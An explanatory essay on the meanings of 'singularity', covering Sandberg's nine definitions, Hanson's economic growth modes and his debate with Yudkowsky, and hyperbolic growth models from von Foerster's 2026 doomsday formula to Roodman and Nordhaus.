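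Chalmers's singularity is also a different event from Vinge's. Vinge's arrives with AI+, a machine clearly more intelligent than any human. Chalmers's is the climb from AI+ to AI++, which is far more intelligent still, so it would not happen if the first machine could not produce a better one. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers used "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for one process.

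Other philosophers have not always kept to this usage. David Thorstad (2024) puts a historical break back into the definition by describing the singularity as an outcome, a fundamental discontinuity in human history after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents.

### Sandberg's nine definitions

Sandberg had sorted people's uses of the word into three in the 1998 discussion. In his 2010 survey he listed nine.

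| Definition | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology allows people to develop the next technology faster |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human |
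| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to new forms of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the rules |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time |

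He noted that few people, if any, thought the last of these plausible. The phase transition definition most easily covers farming and industry, and among the models he reviewed, only Hanson's had several past singularities. An inflexion point can also lie in the past. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire, who fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925.

One of Sandberg's models shows that superhuman intelligence, Vinge's defining condition, could arise without accelerating progress or an intelligence explosion. Suppose human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale, while machine intelligence starts at zero and gains one point every year. Machines overtake people just after year 100. Even at this steady pace, the change might seem sudden, because people notice differences near their own level more than differences far below it.

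Sandberg also examined the equations behind Kurzweil's smooth curve. Kurzweil assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to existing knowledge multiplied by computing resources, and that those resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Knowledge then grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. Sandberg asked why more knowledge would not also increase the resources. If it did, knowledge would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil's claim that there is no mathematical rupture therefore depends on leaving out this feedback.

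He found a "notable lack" of models of the intelligence explosion, and thought that building one might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. So in 2010 the intelligence explosion was the sense of "singularity" with the clearest verbal argument, but one of the least developed mathematically.

### Does the scheme treat Vinge fairly?

Yudkowsky called the Event Horizon thesis the original meaning of "singularity" and credited it to Vinge. His core claim for that school represents Vinge fairly, because it begins with technology that improves on human intelligence. The name and the strong claim, that superhumans are unknowable, represent him less fairly. In 1998 Vinge argued against calling the event a horizon and admitted that he had no decisive argument for thinking superhumans unknowable. In his 2005 slides, he first described the essential change as the development of creativity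 and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, and only then asked why anyone should call this transition a singularity.

The 1993 essay also contains ideas from the other two schools. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady curve of hardware progress, as an advocate of Accelerating Change would, and he expected an intellectual runaway like the one Good described. Sandberg listed him under the prediction horizon but recognised that the essay used "singularity" in several senses. He also called its account of ever faster progress a restatement of Good's model.

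Sandberg credited Bostrom with first noticing the three main groups of meanings. Bostrom's 1998 list included superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky's list has a feedback process in its place, so none of his schools is defined by superhuman intelligence alone, as Vinge's singularity was.

Sandberg gave that condition its own entry and credited it to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. The institute's website defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", which is very close to Vinge's wording in 1993.

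Yudkowsky could answer that he was classifying arguments rather than definitions. His scheme is useful for that because it shows which predictions cannot all be true. It is a poorer guide to what Vinge meant, because readers who reject absolute unpredictability may think they have also rejected Vinge's singularity, when they have rejected only an effect he expected it to have.

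## Why did Robin Hanson call farming and industry singularities?

Hanson first used "singularity" for a future event and only some years later for past ones. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) meant a future burst of very fast economic growth, perhaps a century and a half away. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) put the word in quotation marks and announced a revised paper in which he "basically" predicted a singularity within a century. The revised paper called hunting, farming and industry "growth modes". By his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he was also using "singularity" for the past changes, and he thought the Industrial Revolution was "clearly" worthy of the word.

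### Two million years of output

Hanson's evidence in the revised paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), was a history of world product, the market value of all the goods and services people produce. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two, so the economist Brad DeLong had extended the series using population estimates, which go back much further. Population is a fair substitute for output through most of history because people lived close to subsistence, and a society that learned to produce more usually ended up with more people rather than richer ones. DeLong estimated output per person by assuming that it was linearly related to the population growth rate.

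DeLong had relied on one author's 1960 speculations for dates before 10,000 BC. Hanson replaced them with two later estimates. The first, based on genetic evidence, was about 10,000 people at two million BC. The second was about half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. These are the only points older than 10,000 BC in the finished series of 54.

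### Two ways to combine exponentials

Hanson wanted to know whether a few periods of steady exponential growth could describe the whole series. His first attempt added exponentials together. Suppose nearly all of an economy doubles every 1,000 years, while another part starts at a millionth of that size and doubles every 10 years. The small part hardly affects the total for 150 years. After about 200 years it has doubled 20 times and caught up, and from then on the whole economy doubles about every 10 years. A sum like this gives long stretches of steady growth with fairly quick changes between them.

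The best-fitting sum had four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and its average error was 1.8 per cent. Hanson matched three of the terms to hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year term had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be needed only because the change to industry was slower than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

He therefore tried a formula that economists use to describe how easily one thing can replace another, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the size of the old economy and y the size of the new one, the total is

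C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. For any positive a, the growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two economies' growth rates, and the new economy's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). If a is large, this weight jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when the new economy overtakes the old. If a is close to 0, it rises slowly over a very long time.

Three terms were now enough. The average error was 1.7 per cent, and the formula had as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum.

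| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the largest term | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | see below |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The change to farming was sharp (a = 2.4), while the change to industry was very gradual (a = 0.094). Hanson explained the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

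The fit gives the industrial economy a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy was taking about 15 years to double. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the economy was still in the middle of a long transition from farming to industry. In this fit, the industrial economy's weight reaches one half in 2020, when growth is halfway between the farming and industrial rates and output doubles in about 12.5 years. The weight reaches nine-tenths around 2234, when the doubling time falls to seven years.

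Hanson tested both fits by discarding the data after 1900 and checking what each would have predicted. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase in world product between 1900 and 2000, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The CES fit predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the industrial takeover around 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data did. Its industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly changed. Hanson concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates. He still preferred the CES fit, although the four-term sum's prediction was more accurate.

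### Sixty to 250 times faster

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson first described a singularity loosely, as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" with dizzyingly rapid change afterwards. A more exact definition is implied in his account of what the past cases had in common:

- The economy switches to a growth rate between 60 and 250 times as fast as before.
- The switch takes much less time than the economy had previously needed to double once.

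Farming meets both conditions. Hanson estimated that the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million in the two million years before farming. That is almost nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which he rounded to 250,000. Farming populations then doubled every 900 years, about 250 times as fast, and the switch took a few thousand years. With industry, the doubling time fell from 900 years to 15, making growth 60 times as fast, and the switch took a few centuries.

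Industry meets the second condition less clearly than farming does, because its transition takes less time than the old doubling time, but hardly "much less". Hanson's CES fit can be used to measure how long growth takes to get from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the way to its new rate. For farming it takes about 2,400 years, roughly 1 per cent of the old doubling time of 224,000 years. For industry it takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to around 2234, which is almost half the old doubling time of 909 years.

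The definition doesn't specify what causes the switch, but the switch must be large. Hanson thought the innovations behind farming and industry were far more potent than fire, writing, computers or plastics, since most innovations leave the growth rate of their era unchanged. Yudkowsky's 1998 list of Speed Phases included one for the printing press, which would not count as a singularity under this definition.

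Hanson extended the series backwards by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier growth mode. Over the past 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million years, which together imply that the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years. Hunting economies doubled every 224,000 years, about 150 times as fast, so the arrival of humans would also qualify as a singularity.

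He suggested more tentatively that an earlier era, in which the universe itself grew, ran from shortly after the big bang to the first animals. This gives five eras and four past switches, but the quantity that grows is not the same in all of them. The 150-fold jump compares the size of a brain with the output of a population, and Hanson warned that the two were not directly comparable. The switches to farming and industry are the only ones for which he had the same quantity before and after.

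### A week to a month

Hanson wrote in 2008 that if the next switch were like the last two, the economy's doubling time would soon fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. But a 60-fold speedup would shorten 15 years to three months, and a 250-fold speedup would shorten it to about three weeks.

| Doubling time before the switch | 60 times faster | 250 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
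| 6.3 years | 38 days | 9 days |

The second row is close to Hanson's "week to a month", so he seems to have started from the CES fit's 6.3-year doubling time, though the article does not mention that number. He had explained the difference in a passage that *Next Big Thing* (Treder, 2005) reproduced. There he gave 15 years as the present doubling time and said that the economy was slowly approaching "a real industry doubling time of about six years", 150 times as fast as farming.

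Even so, the published range mixes two sets of numbers. The factor of 60 is correct only if industry doubles the economy every 15 years. If the true figure is 6.3 years, the smaller of the two jumps was 144-fold, and the forecast should be roughly nine to sixteen days. Using 15 years throughout gives three weeks to three months. The forecast is therefore less exact than it looks, though the difference matters little to the question of whether such growth is possible.

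Hanson's other versions of the forecast varied even more. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced the project, gave a range from one month to four years. The CES fit later gave three possible doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The four-term sum, which fitted the same data almost as well, gave about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, because it split the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Neither jump would reach the 60-fold minimum he used in 2008. In the December 2000 abstract, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

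Hanson estimated the date of the next switch by counting doublings. In the 2008 article, he counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new switch already seemed overdue. Brains had doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasted for 16 doublings, the switch would come around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, so he also seems to have assumed that growth would speed up before the switch.

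Hanson expected that if the new transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speeds involved, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change. It might then grow a million-fold in two more years, which is 20 doublings, or one every five weeks on average. When the economist Arnold Kling discussed the article on his blog, a reader asked what it could mean for the world economy to double in a month. Kling (2008) answered that people would be producing twice as much real output every month. He agreed that this required ridiculously fast productivity gains, but said that the gains of the last 50 years would have seemed ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500.

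### A singularity without a smarter mind

Hanson's definition gives forecasters at least two past cases, farming and industry, from which to estimate how fast growth might become, how long the next change might take and when it might begin. Past cases similar enough to a future one for their statistics to be useful are called a reference class. Forecasting from those statistics is called taking the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand is the inside view. Vinge's definition provides no reference class, because no one has ever seen a superhuman machine.

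Hanson dropped the requirement of a superhuman mind. He discussed machine intelligence only as the most likely cause of the next switch. He reasoned that an innovation in one small sector could not cause it, since farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction are each only a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so something that could replace human labour would affect almost everything.

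His preferred candidate was whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record each part of each neuron, and then run a computer model that gave the same outputs for the same inputs. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. Hanson gave three reasons why the economy would then grow much faster:

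- A factory can make a machine worker in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a human one.
- The cost of computing has long been falling faster than the economy has been growing, and the cost of workers would fall with it.
- A faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, which would make computers improve faster still.

Machines had been replacing human labour for centuries, so Hanson had to explain why they had not already made growth jump. He compared human tasks to a landscape and the tasks that machines do best to a rising sea. So far the sea had covered only a little land at a time. Machines had displaced relatively few workers, and when they did, other workers usually earned much more because their tasks became more valuable. But a great many jobs might lie on a plateau at the height of ordinary human ability, and a small rise would then flood nearly all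 of them at once. On this account, growth could jump even if machines improved smoothly and none was cleverer than a person.

Vinge seems to have liked the article. Hanson quoted him as saying that by concentrating on economics it "produces spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness". In the quoted remark, Vinge doesn't say whether farming and industry should be called singularities. In the same post, Hanson complained that the published opening was "a bit too boldly" worded. The published opening had him expecting a discontinuity "more dramatic than" the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in his last draft he had written only that one "may" follow, and had called it "just as dramatic".

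### How much can two jumps show?

Two measured switches are very little basis for a forecast. The Foresight Institute essay that objected to the mathematics of the word "singularity" accepted both of Hanson's past jumps, but argued that a series of roughly constant jumps leads to a real mathematical singularity. Suppose each era lasts for ten doublings and grows 100 times as fast as the one before. An era with a 15-year doubling time lasts 150 years, and the next lasts 18 months. The one after that lasts less than six days, and all later eras end within a week of its start.

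The essay proposed instead that the jumps shrink. The jump was 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry, about a quarter as large, so the next might be 15-fold. The economy would then double every year, about as fast as computers had been improving. Shrinking jumps fit the two past cases as well as Hanson's assumption does, and two cases are too few to decide between them.

The calculation also depends on which of Hanson's doubling times for industry one uses, and can predict an economy that doubles every year or every month. With the CES values, the jumps are 246-fold and 144-fold, so the second is about three-fifths of the first. If the next jump were three-fifths of the second, it would be about 84-fold, and the economy would double every four weeks.

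Hanson did not expect the series to go on forever. He thought growth would run into physical limits within a few decades of the next switch. In 2008 he wrote that people would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, but that it seemed "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". This is a fair defence of using the past cases, but it does not justify the narrow range.

The data for hunting are weaker still. The series has only two points before 10,000 BC, too few to show that growth was steady for two million years. The researchers who supplied the earliest figure said they "cannot reject exponential growth", which is a much weaker claim than having found evidence for it. The population could have grown quickly, crashed and recovered many times between those two points without the series showing it.

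The upper end of Hanson's "60 to 250" range depends heavily on guesses about prehistory. An earlier version of his table, which a reader quoted back to him in 2000, gave hunting a doubling time of 130,000 years and included an extra, slower mode before it. The later version dropped that mode and raised the hunting figure to 224,000 years, which increased the jump to farming from about 143-fold to about 246-fold. The doubling times for farming and industry stayed almost exactly the same, and the jump to farming was more than 100-fold in both versions.

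### Jumps or a smooth curve?

Some researchers doubt that there were separate modes and fit the same history with one smoothly accelerating curve. Hanson compared his fits with the best simple hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours him, but his four-term sum has eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a doubling time for each term, while a simple hyperbola has only two or three. A formula with more adjustable numbers will usually follow past data more closely, whether or not it describes what caused the growth.

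Hanson's CES fit also makes the Industrial Revolution look rather smooth. It implies that growth should have kept speeding up throughout the twentieth century, with the doubling time falling from about 19 years in 1950 to under 14 in 2003. Yet Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that growth had been "relatively steady" over those years, and that the figures gave little support to the idea that it had been accelerating recently. If growth had settled at a doubling time of about 15 years, the switch to industry was complete and had sped growth up about 60-fold. If the doubling time was still falling towards 6.3 years, the switch was larger but unfinished. In the article, Hanson takes the first view when he counts industry as a past singularity and apparently the second when he calculates the forecast.

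### Yudkowsky's objection

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange from their blogs in June and November 2008. Yudkowsky argued that farming and industry were a poor guide to machine intelligence because the same kind of mind had produced both, although he had included them in his own list of accelerating phases ten years earlier.

Yudkowsky distinguished between inventions and the brain that produces them. People have improved their tools, crops and machines enormously, and each improvement has made others easier to find. But the brain has had the same basic structure since people first farmed. Yudkowsky called the brain a protected level because inventions did not change it much. Writing and science changed how people used their brains, but the effect was small compared with what the brain itself contributes.

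A machine that could rewrite its own design would have no such protected level. Each improvement could make it better at finding the next, so its results would alter the relation between effort and results that had held throughout history. Yudkowsky told Hanson, "You are drawing the wrong graph". He thought a useful graph would compare the power of the inventing process with its output, and that plotting output against time would mislead once the inventor began to change.

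He illustrated this with two possible innovations. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would double about every seven years. If it were a machine that thought millions of times faster than people and redesigned itself, he saw no reason why growth should be limited to doubling every month. Predicting a doubling time of one month seemed absurd to him in either case, because it was far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the machine.

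Hanson replied that he had never claimed the growth rate would be the same whatever caused it. His estimate was an average over everything that might come next, and he was uncertain what effect each possibility would have. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the estimate less useful to anyone who already knows that the next innovation will be a self-improving machine. The objection is also weaker against Hanson's own scenario, brain emulation, than against such a machine. Emulated brains would at first have the same design as human ones, though they would differ in number, cost and perhaps speed. Yudkowsky still thought that speed alone should matter, and said he would be "downright indignant" if engineers who thought a million times faster did not make faster progress.

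Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes in the inventor matter most, he argued, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to produce jumps of similar size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

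Yudkowsky said that he had not been thinking of farming as a major innovation. He thought it mattered mostly because it fed far more people, who could then do more inventing, and because its surpluses eventually supported specialists. He also argued that output and population were not good measures of the speed of invention. For example, a new kind of wolf might be 20 per cent better at hunting but need 10 per cent more food. As it replaced the old kind, the number of wolves could fall even though evolution had produced a better hunter. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to some other data if not to the historical record.

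The origin of humans should be the best test, because it is the only switch in Hanson's list in which the mind doing the inventing changed. A jump of only about 150-fold, no larger than the others, would count against Yudkowsky's view. But Hanson had to compare brain size with economic output to estimate this jump, so its similarity to the others may mean nothing.

Yudkowsky also objected to the label. He wrote that using "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving machines was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He thought that grouping these events already assumed they had similar causes, which was the point in dispute. Hanson said he had grouped them by their sudden increases in growth, using concepts that economists had tested for decades. Every grouping ignores some differences, and he thought a grouping should be judged by whether it kept the features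 relevant to the forecast.

In a later essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Another blogger had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson had classed it with brains, humans, farming and industry, all of which had happened. Both took an outside view, and their conclusions depended almost entirely on which class they chose.

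During the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of exponentials didn't continue. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. This estimate is closer to the "may" in his draft for IEEE Spectrum than to the "I expect" that the magazine printed.

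## What does the word mean in mathematical models of growth?

Hanson modeled history as a series of separate exponentials, none of which ever reaches infinity. Other researchers have fitted a single hyperbolic curve to the same history, and they use "singularity" to mean the calendar date, calculated from the curve's formula, at which it reaches infinity.

### How to calculate the date

The simplest version starts from one equation:

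dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of a population or an economy, t is time and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is the same at every size and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises with x. Yakovenko's rule for hyperbolic growth is the case b = 1.

The date follows in four steps.

1. Put everything that involves x on one side: x^(−1−b) dx = a dt.
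2. Integrate from the starting size x₀ at time zero: x₀^(−b) − x^(−b) = a·b·t.
3. Solve for x: x = (x₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b).
4. The bracket shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero when t = x₀^(−b)/(a·b). At that moment x becomes infinite.

The starting growth rate, g, is a·x₀^b, so the time left is 1/(b·g). Suppose an economy is growing at 2 per cent a year and b is 0.5. The time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. If the economy's present size is 1, its size after t years is 1/(1 − t/100)². That is 4 after 50 years, 100 after 90 years and 10,000 after 99 years. An economy that kept growing at 2 per cent would be only about seven times its original size after a century.

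Any b above zero puts the singularity at a finite date, but a smaller b puts it much later. In the same economy, the singularity is 50 years away if b = 1 and 500 years away if b = 0.1.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*. The population given by the formula reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they called doomsday.

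They began with a contrast between people and other animals. Crowded animals compete for food and space, so their populations grow more slowly as they get larger. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and fitted the result to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

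N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, b is about 1.01.

The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was not statistically meaningful. That day was von Foerster's birthday, according to Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026). In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist David Roodman (2020) thought the three had most likely settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other numbers around it.

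The table compares the formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the last comes from Yakovenko.

| Year | Formula, in billions | Estimate, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 1600 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
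| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8 |

On average, the formula came within about 7 per cent of the estimates von Foerster's group used. It does much worse in the first row here, because Johansen and Sornette's figure for the year 1 is three times as high. The formula also fails for the very distant past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

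Its record after 1960 was better than one might expect. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the point when population began to fall behind the prediction to around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994, and a physics blog, *End of the world in 2026?*, puts the change at around 2000. The lines for actual and predicted population cross at a shallow angle, so small differences in the population data are enough to explain the disagreement.

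The rule behind the formula had failed much earlier. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960 and 2.1 per cent in 1980, and keeps rising. According to Johansen and Sornette, actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1970. Bradshaw et al. (2026) find that growth had risen with population for at least a few hundred years, but that this relationship broke down in the 1950s, and that from 1962 growth slowed consistently as population rose. Population stayed above the formula's curve for another thirty years because it had started above it and had been growing faster than the formula required.

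Von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to a problem, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained in 1960. He did not expect the population to become infinite. The paper proposed cutting the birth rate to about half, and IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

When the day came, most of the coverage treated it as a curiosity. Briefly News collected jokes from people who noticed that Microsoft Outlook was down, and pointed out that birth rates in Australia, the United States and China have been falling sharply. *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reproduced a post calling the paper one of the most striking examples of a forecast that helped prove itself wrong. That is doubtful if Bradshaw et al. are right about the dates, because two years is very little time for a journal article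 to change how many children people have.

Ta Nea also wrote that population would have tended to infinity if it had kept growing at the 1960 rate. This is the old confusion between exponential and hyperbolic growth. For the population to become infinite, the growth rate itself had to keep rising. At a constant 1.5 per cent, the formula's rate for 1960, three billion people would have become about eight billion by 2026, which is roughly what happened.

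### Two later fits

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise in 2001 with United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, DeLong's estimates of world output and several stock market indices. A plain curve of von Foerster's type, with an added constant, reached an infinite population in 2078. The same kind of curve reached infinity in 2067 for one American share index and in 2068 for another. Johansen and Sornette considered these dates unreliable because the data swung widely around the trend.

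They then assumed that the swings had a pattern, and their second formula adds a wave whose peaks get closer together as the end approaches. Each gap is almost three times as long as the next. This formula followed the population data about four times more closely, and its best fit put the date at 2056. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the series, dropping early points from some and late points from others. Seven agreed reasonably well and gave them an estimate of 2052, give or take ten years. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, differed significantly.

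The closer fit is weak evidence for the wave, because the formula has seven adjustable numbers and the population series has few points, most of them recent. A second solution, with a slightly different wave, put the date at 2079.

The explanation for the rising growth rate comes from a model by the economist Michael Kremer. In it, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Better technology raises output, but people stay at subsistence because the extra output feeds extra children, who have more ideas. As a result, the growth rate is proportional to population, so b = 1. The mechanism stops working once richer people choose to have fewer children.

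Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They argued that singularities in nature are always smoothed out, and gave the example of a coin spinning on a table. In theory the coin wobbles faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but in practice friction stops it shortly before the end. Growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the date they predicted for the singularity. That gap was only 4 per cent of the period they studied, so they took the slowdown as a sign that the world was already entering a new regime. But continued acceleration would have supported their theory too. Unless they specify in advance how early the slowdown may come, it is hard to say what population figures would count against the theory.

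Roodman's 2020 model replaced the smooth curve with one that allows for chance events. The growth rate of world output is the sum of a term that rises with output, a constant for wear and decay, and a random shock. If an epidemic delays an invention by centuries, for example, the model continues from the smaller economy that results. Roodman estimated the model on output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 by calculating how likely each observation was under the model, given the one before.

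His preferred estimate of b was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the economy of 2019, half of the simulated futures reached infinity by 2047, and the chance of never reaching it was about one in 10^69. Including estimates back to a million BCE and annual figures after 1950 moved the 2047 date to 2060, and fitting population instead of output moved it to 2175.

The extreme confidence depends on the model being right, and Roodman found two periods that it fits badly. Output grew faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and up to 1913. From 1960 onwards, it fell further and further below the model's predictions. Ignoring shocks and decay, the formula for the time left implies that, with b = 0.55, output must currently be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year to become infinite in 28 years. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which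 is only about 3.7 per cent a year.

He did not conclude that output would become infinite. Real investment takes time, people change how much they invest, and the Earth receives only so much usable energy. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources, and the same feedback that had produced the explosion drove output to zero. He thought the world economy was less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could speed up dramatically or collapse.

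### Faster and faster without infinity

Economists who write about artificial intelligence have often used "singularity" in a weaker sense. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, applied it to a boundary after which growth "will accelerate sharply" as improvements in computing spread through the economy, without requiring anything to become infinite.

In Nordhaus's model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers can replace labour. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1 per cent relative to wages. If firms respond by using 1.25 per cent more computing relative to labour, they spend a larger share of their money on it. The fast-improving part of the economy then carries more weight, and overall growth speeds up. If they use only 0.8 per cent more, its share shrinks, and the slowly improving part holds growth back. Hanson's *Failed Singularity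 Model* reports that Nordhaus's typical simulation used the figure of 1.25, kept the amount of labour fixed and made capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and that growth accelerated although the pace of innovation stayed constant.

Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as this boundary gets closer, and compared them with economic data. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, goes through all six, beginning with these two:

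- Productivity growth should be speeding up, but it has been slowing down.
- The share of income that goes to the owners of capital should be rising towards 100 per cent.

By Hanson's count, the best estimates contradicted four of the six predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100 according to the forum summary.

The tests are good evidence against a gradual approach of the kind his model describes, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. If most human jobs lie on a plateau, as Hanson suggested, machines could improve for decades with little effect on productivity figures and then replace most workers within a short time. The results also cannot reflect AI systems released since the final version of the paper appeared in 2021.

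A chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones supplied a distinction that keeps the two mathematical ideas apart. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, state it this way:

- In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output is finite at every date.
- In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

As an example of the first type, suppose growth starts at 2 per cent a year and gains a tenth of a percentage point every year. After a century the growth rate is 12 per cent and the economy is about 1,100 times its original size. The growth rate will eventually pass any given figure, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Nordhaus's model appears to be of this type. Once capital earns nearly all income, the growth rate itself rises by roughly 10 per cent a year if people save a constant share of their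 income, so growth becomes very fast but never infinite. Von Foerster's formula is of the second type.

Trammell and Korinek list a permanent rise in the growth rate as a separate possibility. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. Hanson's past singularities are all of this kind, so the event he thought "clearly" deserved the word is not an explosion of either type under Trammell and Korinek's classification.

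The same mathematics applies to Good's intelligence explosion. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model from the work of Aghion and his co-authors in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current level. If each gain makes the next one harder (b below zero in the equation at the start), the growth rate falls towards zero. If each gain makes the next one easier (b above zero), capability becomes infinite in finite time. In the borderline case (b equal to zero), capability grows exponentially.

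Aghion and colleagues cite Good, Vinge and Kurzweil for the idea of growth that becomes unlimited in finite time. This is unfair to Vinge, who told Benford in 1998 that his singularity did not require anything to become infinite, and to Kurzweil, whose curves stay finite.

In recent work, physicists use the word more than economists do. Yakovenko's 2025 paper is about a finite-time singularity in exactly von Foerster's sense. Charles Jones takes up Nordhaus's question in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), but in the abstract he writes only that growth rates may "accelerate". He thinks "weak links" will probably slow the acceleration. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. If a machine does half of a job instantly and a person still does the other half at the old speed, the job gets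 done only twice as fast.

### One curve or several

How we interpret the agricultural and industrial revolutions depends on the model. On a single hyperbolic curve, both are part of the approach to the singularity, which occurs only at the end date. When Roodman plotted world output against the years remaining until 2050, with both scales logarithmic, the two revolutions appeared only as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. No point on such a line separates one era from another. With b = 1, each doubling takes half of the remaining time, whether in the Stone Age or the age of steam.

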